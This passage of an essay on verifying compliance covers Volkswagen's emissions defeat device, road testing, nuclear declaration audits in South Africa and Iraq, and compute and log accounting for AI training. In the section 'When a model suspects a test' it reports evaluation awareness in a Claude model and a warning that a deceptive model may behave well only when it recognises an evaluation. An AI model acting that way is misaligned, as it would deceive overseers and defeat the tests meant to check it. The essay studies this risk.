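2. As the car moves, the software compares the distance covered with the time elapsed. It stores an upper and a lower limit on that distance for each of up to seven patterns, several of which closely match official tests.
3. Once the car has strayed outside the limits of every pattern, the software rules out a test and leaves the clean mode.
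4. The engine can then recirculate less exhaust gas, which produces more NOx but less soot, so the soot filter lasts longer.

The software only had to avoid mistaking a test for an ordinary drive. If it misidentified an ordinary drive as a test, the car would just run clean for a while. General Motors had used a simpler version in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, so a Cadillac with its air conditioning on was not being tested.

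Volkswagen certified to regulators that its cars met emissions limits, much as a defence contractor reports its own security score. Regulators could also run the test themselves, but this did not reveal the violation because the cars passed every time.

### Measurements on the road

The study that exposed the gap began because the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean, according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the engine research centre at West Virginia University. The researchers were not looking for fraud. The centre received about $69,000 for the work (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on Californian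 motorways, city streets and mountain roads. California's regulator tested two of the cars in its laboratory, and WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both as Volkswagens.

| Car | NOx on the road, compared with the US limit | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | 15 to 35 times | About half the limit |
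| Volkswagen with urea injection | 5 to 20 times | Under two fifths of the limit |
| Third car, with urea injection | At or below the limit, but about 10 times on hills | Not tested |

The first Volkswagen therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as in the laboratory. Cold engines could not explain this, because the team started its road tests with warm engines. None of the cars showed a fault code. Daniel Carder, one of the engineers, later said that a gap of three or four times would not be surprising (WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017)). The second Volkswagen met the limit at a steady 120 km/h on flat stretches of a 4,000 km trip.

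The road tests showed a problem but not its cause, and Thompson and colleagues drew no conclusions about any cars other than the three they tested. Regulators demanded an explanation from Volkswagen, which announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. On 3 September 2015, more than a year after the study, Volkswagen engineers admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings, meant to run only during certification tests (DieselNet, *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*).

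According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 cars in the US were affected, with emissions of up to 40 times the limit. The software was reportedly in 11 million vehicles worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service. Volkswagen pleaded guilty and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. The US Department of Justice announced that one of the company's convictions was for destroying documents about the scheme.

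Once Contag and colleagues knew how the software worked, they searched 926 versions of the engine computer's program for it and found a potential cheating function in 406. Nobody can search an AI model's weights in this way, because no engineer wrote them as instructions. Even for cars, a search finds only the kind of function it was designed to find. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a test, and a Fiat 500X contained no trace of Volkswagen's method. But the car's software cleaned the NOx trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, which is longer than the European laboratory test of about 20 minutes.

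In September 2015 the EPA responded by telling manufacturers that it would add checks for cheating software and no longer rely on laboratory tests alone (NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015)). An EU working group was already adding road tests to the approval process by 2014 (ICCT 2014). Since September 2017, new models in the EU have had to pass a road test, though at first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

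A road test measures what a car emits where people drive, which is what emission limits were meant to control. It doesn't establish that the car has no cheating software. Road tests matter beyond the Volkswagen case because diesel cars that had passed in the laboratory emitted on average 2.3 times the limit in real use, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition, and much of that excess may have involved no deception.

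### When a model suspects a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a related problem in AI models in December 2026. According to the Chinese news site iFeng Tech, in one of AISI's tests a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended). AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes more generally that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

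Good behaviour in a recognisable test is weak evidence of behaviour elsewhere, and in this one important respect the comparison with Volkswagen holds. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception might appear harmless when it recognises an evaluation and act differently in real use. In its own analysis, Anthropic linked internal signs of such recognition to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of its test transcripts. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company barely estimates how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

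The comparison fails in other respects. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately built a switch and took test drives to check that it worked, and there is no evidence that Anthropic did anything similar. Suspicion of a test is also not the same as a change in behaviour. There is no figure for ordinary use to compare with the 96%. If the suspicion were as common when the model was working for real customers, it would not help the model distinguish tests from real work.

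A road test for AI models would also be harder to design. A car emits NOx on every drive, so an inspector only has to measure it. A model rarely has an opportunity to do something dangerous in ordinary use, so an evaluator usually has to stage one, and the model may detect the test from the staging.

### South Africa's uranium

South Africa had secretly built six nuclear bombs and begun a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered the programme dismantled in 1990. The country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and that October it gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of its nuclear material and facilities. The list included the uranium from the bombs, but the government did not disclose the weapons programme until March 1993.

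The IAEA distinguishes between the correctness and the completeness of such a declaration. A declaration is correct if everything on the list exists in the stated amount, which inspectors can check by weighing and sampling. It is complete if nothing is missing from the list. Completeness is a claim of absence, so inspectors cannot verify it by weighing the declared uranium.

To judge completeness, the inspectors reconstructed how much bomb-grade uranium South Africa could have made. Natural uranium contains about 0.711% of the isotope uranium-235, and an enrichment plant splits it into a small, rich product and a large amount of poor waste. The plant cannot create or destroy uranium-235, so the amount going in must equal the amount coming out. If F is the weight of uranium fed in, and x_F, x_P and x_W are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, product and waste, the weight of the product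 is

P = F × (x_F − x_W) / (x_P − x_W).

Enriching 100 tonnes of natural uranium to 90% uranium-235 yields 458 kg if the waste still contains 0.30% uranium-235, and 514 kg if it contains 0.25%. The difference of about 55 kg is roughly what one of South Africa's bombs contained. A small error in measuring the waste could therefore hide enough uranium for a bomb, or make an honest country look as if it were hiding that much.

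The inspectors' early calculations showed apparent discrepancies. To resolve them, they went through years of daily operating records of when the plant had run, what had gone in and what had come out. South Africa had destroyed most of the bombs' technical drawings before it disclosed the programme, but records of the uranium's movements had survived. These had to match both the plant's records and the metal in storage, so a forger would have had to falsify all of them consistently.

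The government also invited the IAEA to visit any site at any time, within reason. Inspectors went to former weapons factories, interviewed people who had worked there and watched South Africa make its test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable. The ordinary rules, which concentrated on declared nuclear material, would have given them access to few of these places.

In September 1993 the IAEA reported that the amount of bomb-grade uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with South Africa's declaration. It had found no indication that the list was incomplete or that the weapons programme had continued. The IAEA did not claim that nothing was hidden, and neither do Brundage and colleagues in their sample audit conclusion. But three weeks of queries to a chatbot would probably miss a great deal, whereas to deceive the IAEA, South Africa would have had to falsify records, keep employees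 silent and hide a store of uranium.

The IAEA acknowledged that completeness is inherently difficult to verify in a country with a long nuclear history, and it kept the option of returning to South Africa. It did not conclude that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use until about 2010, after South Africa had accepted broader inspection powers.

### Iraq's missing records

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and destroy them under international supervision. In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed many of them and kept few records. It later admitted this and asked the inspectors to believe that the weapons were gone.

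Iraq said that it had made 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it all. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, told the Security Council in January 2003 that there was no convincing evidence of the destruction. He also described an Iraqi air force document which suggested that Iraq had used 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared, leaving those bombs unaccounted for.

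The inspectors tried to reconstruct the quantities, as the IAEA had in South Africa. They estimated that some missing nutrients for growing bacteria would have been enough for 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. But this was only what Iraq could have made, since nutrients can spoil or go unused. Anthrax poured into the ground also leaves no metal for inspectors to weigh. Destroyed bombs were easier to check, and inspectors dug up the remains of most of the 157 that Iraq said it had filled with biological agents and destroyed at one site.

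Iraq's central claim turned out to be largely true. After the invasion in March 2003, an American-led team searched the country and found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and probably its biological weapons soon afterwards, though the team too lacked the records to document all of it.

The inspectors had good reason to doubt Iraq's account unless documents supported it, because Iraq had denied having an offensive biological weapons programme until 1995. The Security Council had also put the burden of proof on Iraq, as the EDPB puts it on developers. That rule can't help someone who has already destroyed the records and is now telling the truth.

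### Counterparts in model training

Computation is the nearest equivalent of uranium in model training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for every token. For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights and about 15 trillion tokens, that gives 3.6 × 10^25 operations, close to the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta reports. An inspector who knew how many chips a developer had, how long they had run and how heavily they were used could estimate the total computation and compare it with the amount needed for the declared training. A large surplus would suggest an undeclared model or undeclared data.

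This balance is far too coarse for most of the duties in dispute. An error of 1% corresponds to 150 billion tokens, or more than two million novels the length of *The Great Gatsby*. Even a perfect measurement would not reveal that a developer had substituted a pirated novel for a licensed one of the same length, because training on either takes the same amount of computation. Uranium that goes into a bomb is missing from the store, but a developer can train on a file, keep the original and give away a thousand copies without creating a discrepancy in the balance.

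A training log is a closer counterpart to the plant's records made at the time. The log has to agree with the finished weights, much as those records had to agree with the stored uranium, though a check of the log can miss small additions. The records must also survive, but developers have legitimate reasons to delete training data, including privacy law. A developer that never used a certain book, but deleted its files and kept no log, would be in Iraq's position if the author sued. It could avoid this by keeping a hash of every file, with proof of the date.

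Inspectors' access beyond declared sites depends partly on law. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, but neither power gives it a general right to search data centres that a developer has not declared. Britain's ICO came closer to such a search when it seized Cambridge Analytica's computers under warrant.

Such searches would work best for the largest training runs. Nuclear inspectors look for enrichment plants because a plant is much harder to hide than the uranium it produces, and a run on 16,000 chips also needs a large building and a lot of electricity. Training an existing model a little further takes far less equipment, and copying its weights takes almost none. South Africa opened its sites because it wanted other countries to believe it had disarmed. A developer with trade secrets on its servers would need a similarly strong reason to let inspectors in.
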